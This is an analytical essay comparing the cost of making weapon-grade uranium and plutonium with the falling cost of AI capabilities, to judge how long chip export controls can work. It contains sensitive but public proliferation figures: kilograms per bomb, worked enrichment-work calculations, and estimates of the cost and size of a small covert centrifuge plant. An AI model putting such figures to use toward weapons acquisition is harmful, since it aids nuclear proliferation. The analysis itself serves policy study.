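# The Cost of Nuclear Weapons Material, the Falling Cost of AI Capabilities, and How Long Control of Compute Can Last

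## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 1945 governments have tried to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, largely by controlling the uranium and plutonium needed to make them. The United States took a similar approach to AI in October 2022, when it barred sales to China of the computer chips most useful for AI. Researchers have also proposed chip registries, inspections and treaties, many of them borrowed from the nuclear system. The comparison is weaker on cost, because making the material for a bomb is still a large industrial job after eighty years, while the cost of building an AI system of any given ability falls several-fold each year. If both are true, a limit on chips can delay the spread of an ability but cannot prevent it, so it matters a great deal whether the delay is ten years or one.

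### Why the material is the hard part

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction, in which a neutron splits a nucleus, releasing energy and more neutrons that split further nuclei. Each bomb uses up its own fissile material. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a slightly different mass) needed for a weapon. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The two isotopes behave almost identically, so separating them is difficult and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009), calls enrichment the main barrier to making uranium fit for a weapon. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it is at least 20% uranium-235, though weapon designers prefer 90% or more. Companies sell enrichment by the separative work unit (SWU), a measure of the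 effort required.

Plutonium barely exists in nature. A reactor makes it by bombarding uranium-238 with neutrons, and a reprocessing plant then separates it from the used fuel. This chemical separation is easier than enrichment because it separates different elements, but the used fuel is so radioactive that operators have to work by remote control behind heavy shielding.

A bomb does not need much plutonium or weapon-grade uranium. *Managing Military Uranium and Plutonium* (Bunn and Holdren, 1997) gives 4 to 6 kg of plutonium as the usual published figure and about three times that for weapon-grade uranium. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group, estimates that a first-generation uranium weapon needs about 25 kg. One person can carry that much, and neither material gives off enough radiation to deter a thief, but the plants that make these materials are hard to hide.

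Design is a smaller obstacle, as the United States found when it tested this in the "Nth Country Experiment", whose declassified records the National Security Archive (2025) has published. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a bomb using only unclassified literature. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a plutonium design, and James Frank, a Livermore veteran, told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory had picked people from the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and he thought that understanding passes between countries much less easily than blueprints do. The team did not build anything, but what would have stopped them from making a bomb was the lack of plutonium. The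 Archive still ranks access to fissile material as the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Bunn and Holdren estimated that a state able to buy the material on a black market could cut its programme from a decade to months or less.

### Compute, training, and a capability held still

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies three technical inputs to an AI model: data, algorithms and compute. Compute means both computing operations and the chips that perform them. Researchers count the operations in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation. Data and algorithms are information that anyone can copy, while chips are physical objects that customs officers can count.

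Training builds a model by running a vast body of text or other data through a computer and adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. It is a large, one-off expense. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but so many people use these systems that inference accounts for most AI compute. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models. A compute threshold is a legal or treaty limit stated as an amount of compute or a number of chips. For example, a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to notify the government of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

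Two cost trends in AI run in opposite directions and are easy to confuse. Each year's best model tends to cost more to train than the last, because developers keep buying more compute. But the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, such as a given score on a given test, falls over time, because newer chips perform more operations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer operations.

The annual reduction factor, g, is the number that divides the cost of a fixed capability each year, so a capability that cost C₀ at the start costs C₀ / gᵗ after t years. If g = 3, matching a model that cost $100 million to train costs about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. The capability is fixed only as measured by a particular test, and two models with the same score can differ in anything the test leaves out.

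### The argument in four steps

1. Nuclear weapons spread slowly, partly because their material stayed expensive to make and its production stayed hard to hide.
2. Advanced AI chips look like a similar chokepoint.
3. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls fast.
4. So control of AI through compute is temporary.

The first step includes the word "partly" because there are also political barriers. Bunn and Holdren call limited access to material the primary *technical* barrier and list the political barriers separately, above all the norm embodied in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It is also uncertain whether the cost stayed constant. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary in the 1960s, thought the cost of acquiring nuclear weapons might fall by a factor of two to five.

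The conclusion does not depend on the nuclear history. If a rule keeps outsiders below some amount of compute, and the compute needed for a given capability keeps shrinking, the capability will eventually need less than that amount, whatever happened with uranium. The history adds a contrast, which is that control lasted for bombs because the cost did not collapse, so it will not last for AI, where the cost is falling. But if enrichment did get much cheaper and weapons still spread slowly, the contrast fails, because something other than cost was holding weapons back, and the same might be true of AI.

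Temporary controls can still be useful. The control window is the time between a capability's first appearance and the moment when actors outside control can obtain it, and a state can do a lot in a long window. Sastry and colleagues favour compute controls but accept the fourth step almost as it stands. They expect progress in hardware and software to erode these controls, and they describe the controls' purpose as influencing "not whether but when" a capability reaches people.

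### Three costs under one word

"Expensive" can mean three different things in this argument.

The price of one more unit is what an actor already in the business pays for another bomb's worth of material. The cost of entry is what a newcomer pays before producing the first unit. Livermore's experiment shows how much the two can differ. C. R. Henry, a colleague of the physicists, estimated that a small country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time to build and about $10 million a year to run. The complex could produce five to ten bombs a year, so each additional bomb would cost one to two million dollars, while the first would require the initial $60 million.

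The third cost is that of entering in secret, for which Henry gave no figure. A government that wants to hide its programme has to buy parts without alerting the sellers, conceal the buildings and keep its scientists quiet. It also risks discovery, which can lead to sanctions or to bombing, as at Iran's Natanz and Fordow sites in June 2025. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross borders in any number. This cost matters most to the spread of weapons, and it can stay high while the other two fall. A drop in the market price of a SWU is therefore weak evidence that bombs have become easier to get.

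AI has the same three costs in different proportions. The cost of one more unit is the cost of another hour of chip time or another answer from a running model. The cost of entry is the cost of a training run that reaches the capability and the staff to manage it, or nearly nothing for someone who can download a suitable open-weight model. Secret entry requires gathering the chips without a seller, a cloud company or an intelligence agency noticing. Today's largest training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.

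But for a fixed capability, that footprint shrinks as the required compute falls. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls to protect privacy and ordinary business. Once a capability falls within that exemption, developing it secretly costs no more than developing it openly, because nobody monitors computing at that scale. The price of secret entry could therefore fall faster than the price of open entry, so the price of a SWU and the cost of training a model are the wrong figures to compare.

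### The case for treating chips as fissile material

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, on topics ranging from the secrecy of the Manhattan Project to liability law for power stations. The works on chips adapt the idea that regulators who cannot police how people use a technology can instead control a scarce input needed to make it.

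Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the strongest version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where their stated goal is "to treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Both take an intricate and costly industrial process to make. The amount of compute largely determines what a model can do, much as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield, and they cite a correlation of over 95% between a model's compute and its benchmark performance. Chips are also physical, so a government can license each sale, inspect the buyer and punish diversion. They think rival powers could agree on this because neither side gains if terrorists get the chips, just as Washington wanted Moscow to guard its uranium after the Soviet collapse to keep it from terrorists. The correlation supports their argument less than it seems to, because more compute can bring more ability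 even while the compute needed for any given ability falls every year.

Sastry and colleagues draw the parallel more carefully, comparing training to enrichment, a single chip to a centrifuge, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They find chips easier to control in one respect, because some steps in making an advanced chip depend on a single company, while each of the dual-use goods monitored by the Nuclear Suppliers Group (the group of states that polices nuclear exports) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips can also have built-in controls, which uranium cannot. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) rates AI chips as far more manageable than uranium for that reason, and Hendrycks and colleagues want chips that report their location and shut down if someone moves them to the wrong country.

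An online forum post, *Bring ban faster SIMD semiconductors into the Overton window*, puts the argument most bluntly when it says that "SIMD chips are the enriched uranium of AI". SIMD chips perform one instruction on many pieces of data at once. The post points out that research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget and that the physics was never the bottleneck. It argues that even if 99% of the world's AI researchers were persuaded to behave, the remaining 1% could still do the harm, whereas a chip factory depends on thousands of suppliers with assets that a government can seize.

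*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a treaty called the "Secure Chips Agreement", under which states that accept safeguards and track their chips could buy the most advanced chips in bulk, and other states could not. On this view, the export controls of October 2022 began such a regime.

### The case that the analogy fails

The debate continues. In autumn 2026 alone, Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argued that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argued that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks for it.

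AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) makes the sharpest case against treating chips like nuclear material. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members hold something that nobody else can get. In its view, plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but chips do not, or will not for long, because smugglers already move them to China in quantity, Chinese firms have every incentive to learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Technical knowledge can also spread without limit. The paper accepts that export controls still give the controlling country "a window of time" before others catch up. Sastry and colleagues say something similar, so the two sides differ less over whether control lasts than over whether a nuclear-style regime is worth building to hold a temporary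 lead.

Klyman and Piliero concede that bombs and large AI models both need finite physical inputs, and that restricting chips can limit who builds the most advanced models. But they argue that once a developer releases a model openly, very little can stop its spread, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little more training. They add that nuclear fuel for power stations is visibly different from bomb material, while the same AI model that helps a chemist find a drug may help a terrorist make a nerve agent. They also list "is becoming much cheaper" among the traits that belong to AI and not to nuclear weapons.

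The point about copying is the hardest for defenders of the analogy to answer, and Sastry and colleagues raise it themselves. Bomb designs have leaked for decades without much effect, because anyone who obtains a design must still do all the enriching. Model weights, by contrast, are the result of training, so whoever obtains them skips the stage that chip controls restrict. Hendrycks and colleagues respond by proposing to protect weights from theft as well, but that does nothing about weights that a company publishes. Published models are close behind the best closed ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

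Two replies remain. The first is that the analogy can be useful even where it fails; Hatz considers it useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The second is that a downloaded model still needs chips to run. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The remaining protection depends on how many chips it takes to run a model, which is far fewer than it takes to train one.

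## What it costs to make the material for one bomb

An enrichment plant separates natural uranium, called the feed, into two streams. The smaller stream, the product, has a higher share of uranium-235 than the feed, and the larger one, the waste or "tails", has a lower share. Enrichment only sorts atoms, so all the uranium-235 in the product must come from the feed. Because natural uranium is only 0.711% uranium-235 and plants leave some of that in the tails, a few kilograms of product require tonnes of feed.

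NTI thinks a first-generation weapon needs about 25 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Making that much takes about 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a level that Holdren (2026) calls typical in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*. Each kilogram of product requires 218 kg of natural uranium feed, which is the gap between product and waste (90% minus 0.3%) divided by the gap between feed and waste (0.711% minus 0.3%). Of the 38.8 kg of uranium-235 in the feed, 22.5 kg ends up in the product and 16.3 kg leaves with the waste.

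### Counting the effort

The weight of the feed does not show how much sorting the plant did. The industry measures that in SWU, and EIA's *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026), from the US government's energy statistics agency, gives the formula:

SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

V(x) = (1 − 2x)·ln((1 − x)/x)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed in kilograms, and xp, xw and xf are the fractions of uranium-235 in each, so 90% is written as 0.9. V is the "value function", which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, and ln is the natural logarithm. The value function is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture gets purer in either one. The SWU total is the combined value of the product and waste minus the value of the feed.

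| Stream | Mass (kg) | Share of U-235 | V(x) | Mass × V(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 25 | 90% | 1.758 | 44 |
| Waste | 5,431 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 31,345 |
| Feed | 5,456 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 26,566 |

The example requires 44 + 31,345 − 26,566, or about 4,800 SWU. The weapon-grade product contributes only 44 of these, and nearly all the rest comes from removing a little uranium-235 from more than five tonnes of material.

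An operator can use less natural uranium by doing more enrichment work, or the reverse. If the plant left 0.2% uranium-235 in the waste instead of 0.3%, the same 25 kg would take 4.4 tonnes of natural uranium but about 5,700 SWU. Operators choose the level depending on whether uranium or enrichment is cheaper at the time.

Once the operator has fixed the three shares, though, the number of SWU does not depend on the technology, as Holdren points out. A better machine can make each SWU cheaper, but it cannot reduce the number of SWU needed to make 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium. Nobody has found such a minimum for AI, where a better algorithm can reach the same test score with fewer operations.

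The 25 kg figure is approximate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, plans its inspections around a "significant quantity" of 25 kg of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. At 90% enrichment, that is 27.8 kg of metal, which takes about 5,400 SWU to produce. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading the agency's figure as the minimum for a bomb. It is the approximate amount at which inspectors can no longer rule out a bomb, and it allows for manufacturing losses. Holdren uses 50 kg for the simplest kind of weapon and about half that for more efficient ones. The cost per bomb could therefore be twice the figures below.

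### What a power company would pay

US power companies paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, according to EIA. At that price, the 4,800 SWU in the example cost about $520,000. The spot price, which applies to a single purchase for early delivery, was about $200 per SWU at the end of 2025, which would raise the cost to nearly $1 million. The two prices differ because most buyers still pay under contracts they signed years ago. Centrus Energy (2026), an American company that sells enrichment, reports that the average price it bills lags published prices by several years.

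The natural uranium costs more than the enrichment. Mines sell uranium as concentrate, and the 5.5 tonnes are equivalent to about 14,200 pounds of it. That costs about $830,000 at EIA's 2025 average of $58.46 a pound, or $1.2 million at the end-of-July 2026 spot price of $86.36 reported in Nuclear News' *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report* (2026). The uranium and enrichment together cost between $1.4 million and $2.2 million, excluding the smaller expense of turning the concentrate into a gas.

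A deal between Russia and the United States provides a check on these numbers. From 1995 to 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium from its weapons programme into reactor fuel and sold it to the United States. Centrus Energy's *Megatons to Megawatts* describes this as an $8 billion programme and the uranium as enough for 20,000 warheads, which works out to 25 kg and $400,000 per warhead. The Arms Control Association reports that early assessments put the value at about $12 billion, or $600,000 per warhead. According to the EIA, the American side paid Russia for the SWU and gave it natural uranium in return for the rest, so these figures should be compared with the enrichment cost alone. They are in older dollars but are close to the $520,000 in the example.

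By these measures the enrichment for a bomb costs about as much as a house in an expensive city. US power companies bought 13 million SWU in 2025, about 2,700 times the amount in the example.

### Why nobody outside control can pay that price

Nobody sells weapon-grade uranium on the open market. Even in the deal with Russia, the US government, which had thousands of warheads of its own, bought only reactor fuel, because Russian plants diluted the uranium before it left the country. Ordinary power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% at most, and regulators license commercial plants to go only a little higher, though Centrus has a licence to reach 20% in one small plant in Ohio.

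World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* lists only three major producers of enriched uranium: Orano in France, Rosatom in Russia and Urenco, which has plants in Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. China's CNNC mainly supplies its home market. Inspectors watch enrichment plants closely because making fuel for power stations takes most of the work needed to make bomb material. Holdren calculates that uranium enriched to 5% has already had 71% of the work needed to bring it to 93%.

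Owning a share in an enrichment plant does not necessarily give a country access to its technology or output. Iran was one of five owners of Eurodif, a large French enrichment plant that opened in the 1970s. The owners had a claim on part of the output but no access to the technology, and the World Nuclear Association notes that even this claim "was constrained in the case of Iran".

Buying a whole plant is no easier. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, reproduced by the Turkish think tank EDAM (2012), exporters should not transfer enrichment or reprocessing plants to a country unless it belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, complies fully with it, and has no open IAEA finding that it breached its inspection agreement. A treaty member that wants a bomb stops qualifying as soon as inspectors find out.

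So the government has to pay for a plant instead of buying SWUs. For large commercial plants, the two costs are fairly close. The World Nuclear Association gives estimates of $2 billion for a plant in Idaho designed to produce 3.3 million SWU a year and $3.5 billion for one in Ohio designed to produce 3.8 million. The owners never completed either plant. That is $600 to $900 per SWU of yearly capacity, so the share of a plant needed to make material for one bomb a year would cost $3 million to $4.5 million.

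A plant's cost does not fall in proportion to its size, however. Centrus Energy's *2025 Annual Report* gives the costs of a very small plant in Ohio. The US Department of Energy provided up to $173 million for a line of 16 centrifuges, then the department and the company spent about $60 million more to finish the line and produce the first 20 kg. A later year of operation had a contract value of $108 million. The World Nuclear Association estimates that each of these unusually large centrifuges provides about 350 SWU a year, so the whole line can provide about 5,600 SWU, slightly more than the example requires. At that output, operating the line costs about $19,000 per SWU, nearly 180 times what power companies pay.

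The Ohio line is an expensive case because it was a demonstration that had to meet American safety and security rules and pay American wages. A government with cheaper labour and fewer rules might spend much less. But Centrus started from a design that the Department of Energy had been developing since the 1980s, while a newcomer has to develop or steal one. The comparison shows that the market price is a poor guide to the cost of a secret plant, though it does not establish what that cost would be.

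A civilian programme can absorb most of this cost. The World Nuclear Association puts the yearly needs of a large power reactor at about 140,000 SWU, which is 29 times the example. A country that builds a plant to fuel one reactor has paid for far more capacity than a weapons programme would need. Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, concede that buying enrichment abroad is often cheaper than building a national plant, but they do not think this deters anyone. They calculate that even if domestic enrichment cost three times the market price, nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more, which a government can defend as insurance against a supply cut-off. The civilian route does sacrifice secrecy, because a declared plant comes with inspectors.

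### Electricity

Until recently some plants still enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. Every commercial plant now uses centrifuges, which spin the gas so that the heavier molecules move outward. Diffusion uses far more electricity. The World Nuclear Association gives about 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) per SWU for diffusion, and the Italian research agency ENEA gives 2,400 to 2,500. World Nuclear University (2025) puts the upper end at 3,000.

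Estimates for centrifuges vary more. The World Nuclear Association gives 40 to 50 kWh and ENEA gives 50 to 60, but Holdren gives 100 to 150.

At 2,400 kWh per SWU, a diffusion plant uses about 11.6 million kWh for the example. A centrifuge plant uses about 240,000 kWh at 50 kWh per SWU, and about 720,000 kWh at the top of Holdren's range. At 10 cents per kWh, roughly what American industry pays, the electricity costs about $1.2 million for the diffusion plant and between $24,000 and $72,000 for the centrifuge plant.

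The power for one SWU by diffusion would thus cost $240, more than an SWU sells for, even at the spot price. In a centrifuge plant, electricity accounts for only $5 to $15 of the $108.70, and the rest has to cover the machines, buildings, staff and owner's profit.

High power demand also makes a plant easier to detect, and a government trying to hide its programme would care more about that than about saving a million dollars per bomb. Kemp, a nuclear engineer, told students at MIT in 2025 that the wartime K-25 diffusion plant in Tennessee covered 44 acres, employed 12,000 people and used three times as much electricity as Detroit. It could make enough material for about 20 bombs a year. He said a centrifuge plant with the same output would fit in a school gymnasium and use about as much power as an office building of that size.

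### The plutonium route

Making plutonium requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant but no enrichment. Reprocessing dates from the US wartime programme, which used some of its plutonium in the Nagasaki bomb (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium*, 2021). Nobody quotes a price for plutonium as they do for a SWU. The best published figure for a newcomer is still C. R. Henry's $60 million from the Livermore experiment, roughly $600 million in today's money. A country with power reactors already has plutonium in its used fuel and lacks only the reprocessing plant. Holdren considers that plant more demanding and dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide.

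### The second bomb

The second bomb costs less than the first because the plant is already built. But it still needs another 5.5 tonnes of natural uranium and another 4,800 SWU, because both requirements grow in proportion to the amount of product. A plant the size of the Ohio line would need about ten months to make the first 25 kg and another ten to make the next, though experience may make the plant run better.

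This also constrains the most experienced nuclear power. According to Centrus, the United States has had no enrichment plant suitable for its national security needs since an old diffusion plant in Paducah, Kentucky, shut down in 2013, and the Department of Energy is drawing down a finite Cold War stock of enriched uranium. Centrus has reason to stress the problem because it hopes to sell the government a replacement, but the underlying fact is not in dispute. American weapon designers have had working blueprints for eighty years and can copy them freely, but someone will still have to enrich more uranium when the stock runs low.

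The same is true of theft. A thief who takes 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium has material for one bomb, which the owner has lost, and would have to steal more to make a second. Someone who steals one copy of an AI model's weights can make any number of further copies.

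## Which nuclear costs fell after 1945 and which did not

Enriching a bomb's worth of uranium takes the same number of SWU today as it did in 1945, but the machines that supply those SWU have become much cheaper, and so has starting a programme from nothing.

### What the first bombs cost

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs, had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, or about $35 billion in today's money, adjusted for consumer prices (Wellerstein 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). The uranium enrichment site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, accounted for 63% of the spending, the plutonium production site at Hanford, Washington, for 21%, and the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos for 4%.

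Oak Ridge's share was so large partly because the project built three kinds of enrichment plant there at the same time. The K-25 diffusion plant cost $512 million, the Y-12 magnetic separation plant cost $478 million, and a smaller plant that used heat cost $16 million. The project also paid for heavy-water plants in case the graphite in Hanford's reactors did not work, but it hardly used these plants during the war.

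Brookings divides the spending up to August 1945 by the four devices the project had produced by then and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. That average spreads the whole cost of a new industry over only its first four products. Nearly three-quarters of the money is listed in the accounts as "plant", which probably means construction and other one-off purchases that would also serve later bombs.

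### The estimate of June 1963

In 1963, the US intelligence agencies jointly estimated that a country with an adequate technical base would spend $140 million to $180 million to reach a first detonation. Each year after that, it would spend $20 million to $30 million to make one or two small plutonium bombs. In today's money, that is $1.5 billion to $1.9 billion, followed by $220 million to $320 million a year. The estimate appears in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963), which the agency released in a fuller version in 2026.

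They wrote that cost was "becoming less a barrier". Uranium, once scarce, was now fairly easy to buy, and the spread of information made expensive mistakes less likely. The Manhattan Project had cost about twenty times as much. A latecomer knew in advance that a bomb would work and could pick one route, while the Americans had paid for several.

In this estimate, material was no longer the main expense. The agencies allotted $40 million to $50 million to buying materials and producing plutonium, less than a third of the total, whereas Oak Ridge and Hanford had accounted for more than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's spending. They allotted $70 million to $90 million to research facilities, some of which would presumably have supported the plutonium work too, and the remaining $30 million to $40 million to designing and making the weapon. The figure for material is close to C. R. Henry's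 estimate, a few years later, of $60 million for a reactor and processing plants, although Henry's complex would have made several times as many bombs.

These figures are for a minimum programme, and real programmes cost more. France had spent $2.5 billion on nuclear work by the end of 1962, about $27 billion in today's money, and the CIA linked at least two-thirds of it to weapons. Larger programmes were much cheaper per bomb. The agencies estimated that a programme able to make 15 to 30 bombs a year would cost $600 million to $700 million up to its first detonation, about four times the cost of the minimum programme for about fifteen times the output.

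The agencies expected political aims to matter more than money or skill. They thought eight countries could build a bomb within a decade. Of these, China, Israel and India later built one. Canada never did, although the agencies thought it could test one within two years of deciding to.

### A plant the size of a cafeteria

The 1963 estimate was for the plutonium route. In 1960, engineers at Union Carbide, the company that ran the Oak Ridge diffusion plant for the government, had estimated what it would cost a foreign country to enrich uranium with centrifuges. *Production of Enriched Uranium for Nuclear Weapons* (Levin, Batch and Von Halle, 1960) covered a complex that could produce 50 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb. The estimate included the facilities that turn ore concentrate into gas and the shop that shapes the finished metal.

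They sorted countries into three classes by industrial strength, with West Germany and Sweden in the first, Brazil and Israel in the second, and Egypt and Cuba in the third. With a centrifuge that German researchers had already built, the complex would cost $44 million in the first class and $62 million in the third, where countries would have to buy ready-made centrifuges and hire foreign advisers. A better centrifuge, designed by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian who had worked on the Soviet centrifuge project, would cut the cost to between $8.5 million and $13 million. The engineers thought it would take about three years to develop.

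Levin, Powers and Von Halle repeated the exercise in *Nth Power Evaluation* (1964), using the results of American centrifuge research. They estimated a cost of $31 million to $44 million with existing machines, and $6.5 million to $9.3 million with machines they expected in five to ten years. They urged the United States and its allies to keep the research secret and control exports of the best machines, because publishing the work would increase the number of countries that could get a bomb this way.

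Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that nearly every state could now build basic 1960s-type centrifuges without foreign help or controlled imports. In a passage quoted in Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, Kemp estimated that a plant able to enrich uranium for one bomb a year might cost "as little as $20 million". A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build it, and it would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator.

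| Plant with enough capacity for about one bomb a year | Cost at the time | Cost in 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 estimate, existing machine | $44–62 million | $490–700 million |
| 1960 estimate, improved machine | $8.5–13 million | $95–145 million |
| 1964 estimate, existing machine | $31–44 million | $330–470 million |
| 1964 estimate, machine expected in 5–10 years | $6.5–9.3 million | $70–100 million |
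| Kemp's 2014 estimate | $20 million | $28 million |
| Ohio demonstration line, actual spending | about $233 million | about $270 million |

Kemp attributes the change mainly to ordinary industrial progress. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he wrote that the technologies for making nuclear weapons "have remained static" while the abilities of states have steadily grown. Machine tools and engineering skills that were exceptional in 1960 became common, so a country could build the old design with the tools and skills it already had.

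### How fast the cost fell

K-25 cost $8.15 billion in 2012 dollars, according to Wellerstein, and could make material for about 20 bombs a year. That is about $400 million for each bomb of yearly capacity, compared with Kemp's figure of $20 million. The cost therefore fell about 20-fold in roughly 70 years, or 4 to 5% a year, which makes the annual reduction factor g about 1.04. If g were 3, the same fall would take less than three years.

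The two figures are not directly comparable, however, because K-25's cost is what the US government spent, in a hurry, on the first plant of its kind, while Kemp's is an estimate of the least that a plant might cost. K-25 was also 20 times larger, and a plant one-twentieth its size would have cost more than a twentieth as much. Kemp told students at MIT in 2025 that making bomb material by diffusion takes about 1,000 enrichment stages in a row, whereas centrifuges need 100 or fewer. A country using diffusion would have needed all 1,000 stages even to make one bomb a year.

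The cost of the smallest plant that works matters more to a newcomer. If K-25 was the smallest option in 1945, that cost fell from $8 billion to $20 million, about 400-fold, or 8% a year. This probably overstates the fall, because the Army was not trying to build a small plant.

The 1964 study is a better starting point because it priced a centrifuge complex of about the right size. The cost fell 12- to 17-fold in the 50 years between the study's estimate for its existing machine and Kemp's plant, or about 5% a year. But the 1964 complex made 50 kg a year, twice what NTI thinks a first weapon needs. If Kemp's plant would make only half as much as that complex, the cost fell closer to 4% a year.

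The cost probably did not fall steadily either. The 1964 engineers expected better rotors to bring most of the drop within ten years, and Kemp's figure is only about a third of their forecast for their best machines. If their forecast was right, the cost dropped sharply once, when centrifuges replaced diffusion, and then declined by about 2% a year.

Kemp's $20 million could also be too low, and no country has published accounts for a plant like the one he describes. The Ohio demonstration line has about the same capacity as that plant and cost more than ten times as much. If Ohio's cost were typical, the cost of enough capacity to make one bomb a year would have roughly halved since K-25, a decline of about 1% a year. Ohio is an expensive case, but its figure is money actually spent. On any of these comparisons, the cost fell far more slowly than the threefold a year used as an example for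 AI.

### The market price of enrichment

The price that power companies pay for enrichment has followed a different pattern. EIA has published the average price that US reactor owners pay per SWU since 2006, and S&P Global reports the agency's recent figures. The last column below adjusts these prices for inflation.

| Year | Average price paid per SWU | In 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | $106.57 | $170 |
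| 2008 | $121.33 | $181 |
| 2010 | $136.14 | $201 |
| 2011 | $136.12 | $195 |
| 2023 | $106.97 | $113 |
| 2024 | $97.66 | $100 |
| 2025 | $108.70 | $109 |

Before adjusting for inflation, companies paid almost the same in 2025 as in 2006. After adjustment, they paid about a third less, but the price rose until 2010, fell by half by 2024 and then began to rise again.

Spot prices moved far more, from about $163 per SWU in 2009 to about $34 in the summer of 2018 and about $200 at the end of 2025. AllMind's *LEU Q4 2018 Earnings Call*, a transcript of a call between Centrus and its investors, dates the upturn to September 2018, when the published spot price rose for the first time since November 2010. Published spot prices cover only part of the market. UxC (2010), a company that publishes them, explained that its spot price left out Russian enrichment.

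These price swings had little to do with the cost of building a centrifuge. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* explains that the most expensive supplier sets the market price, so a cheaper technology can earn its owner large profits without making enrichment much cheaper for buyers. When Wood and colleagues wrote in 2008, two diffusion plants were still running, in the United States and France, and their high electricity costs probably helped keep the price up. Both closed within a few years, and Japan shut its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident, which cut demand. The price climbed again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and Western buyers looked for other suppliers. Russia still supplied 26% of the enrichment that US companies bought in 2025, according to Nuclear News.

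Buyers also have little reason to press for cheaper enrichment. The American Academy estimates that enrichment makes up no more than about 5% of the cost of electricity, so halving its price would barely change a customer's bill. The market is also small. At the 2025 average price, the 12.7 million SWU that US reactor owners bought cost about $1.4 billion. A handful of companies build centrifuges for their own plants and do not sell them to the public, so no mass market drives down their price.

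### Lasers

A laser can in principle enrich uranium with less equipment, by exciting only the molecules that contain uranium-235 so that a plant can separate them. The Australian physicist Michael Goldsworthy and his company Silex developed one such process. US regulators had approved it by 2013, which alarmed anti-nuclear activists, according to an Australian broadcast reproduced by the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The reactor maker GE Hitachi invested in the process.

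The American Academy describes the technology's costs and proliferation risks as significant but extremely hard to evaluate. One open question was whether a successful American plant would encourage other countries to develop their own lasers.

In 2025, more than a decade after the approval, lasers had not displaced centrifuges. Kemp told his students that autumn that all of the world's enrichment capacity used centrifuges except Argentina's. A process that was cheaper and easier to hide could cut costs sharply again, as centrifuges did, but no plant has yet shown what laser enrichment costs at scale.

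### Why real programmes were slow

If enough enrichment capacity for a bomb costs as little as Kemp thinks, many countries should be able to build a plant, and he collected much evidence that they can. Jenkins, reviewing Kemp's 2014 article, reports that 13 of the 20 states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. Nextgov reports that Kemp counted 14 countries that developed centrifuges with minimal resources.

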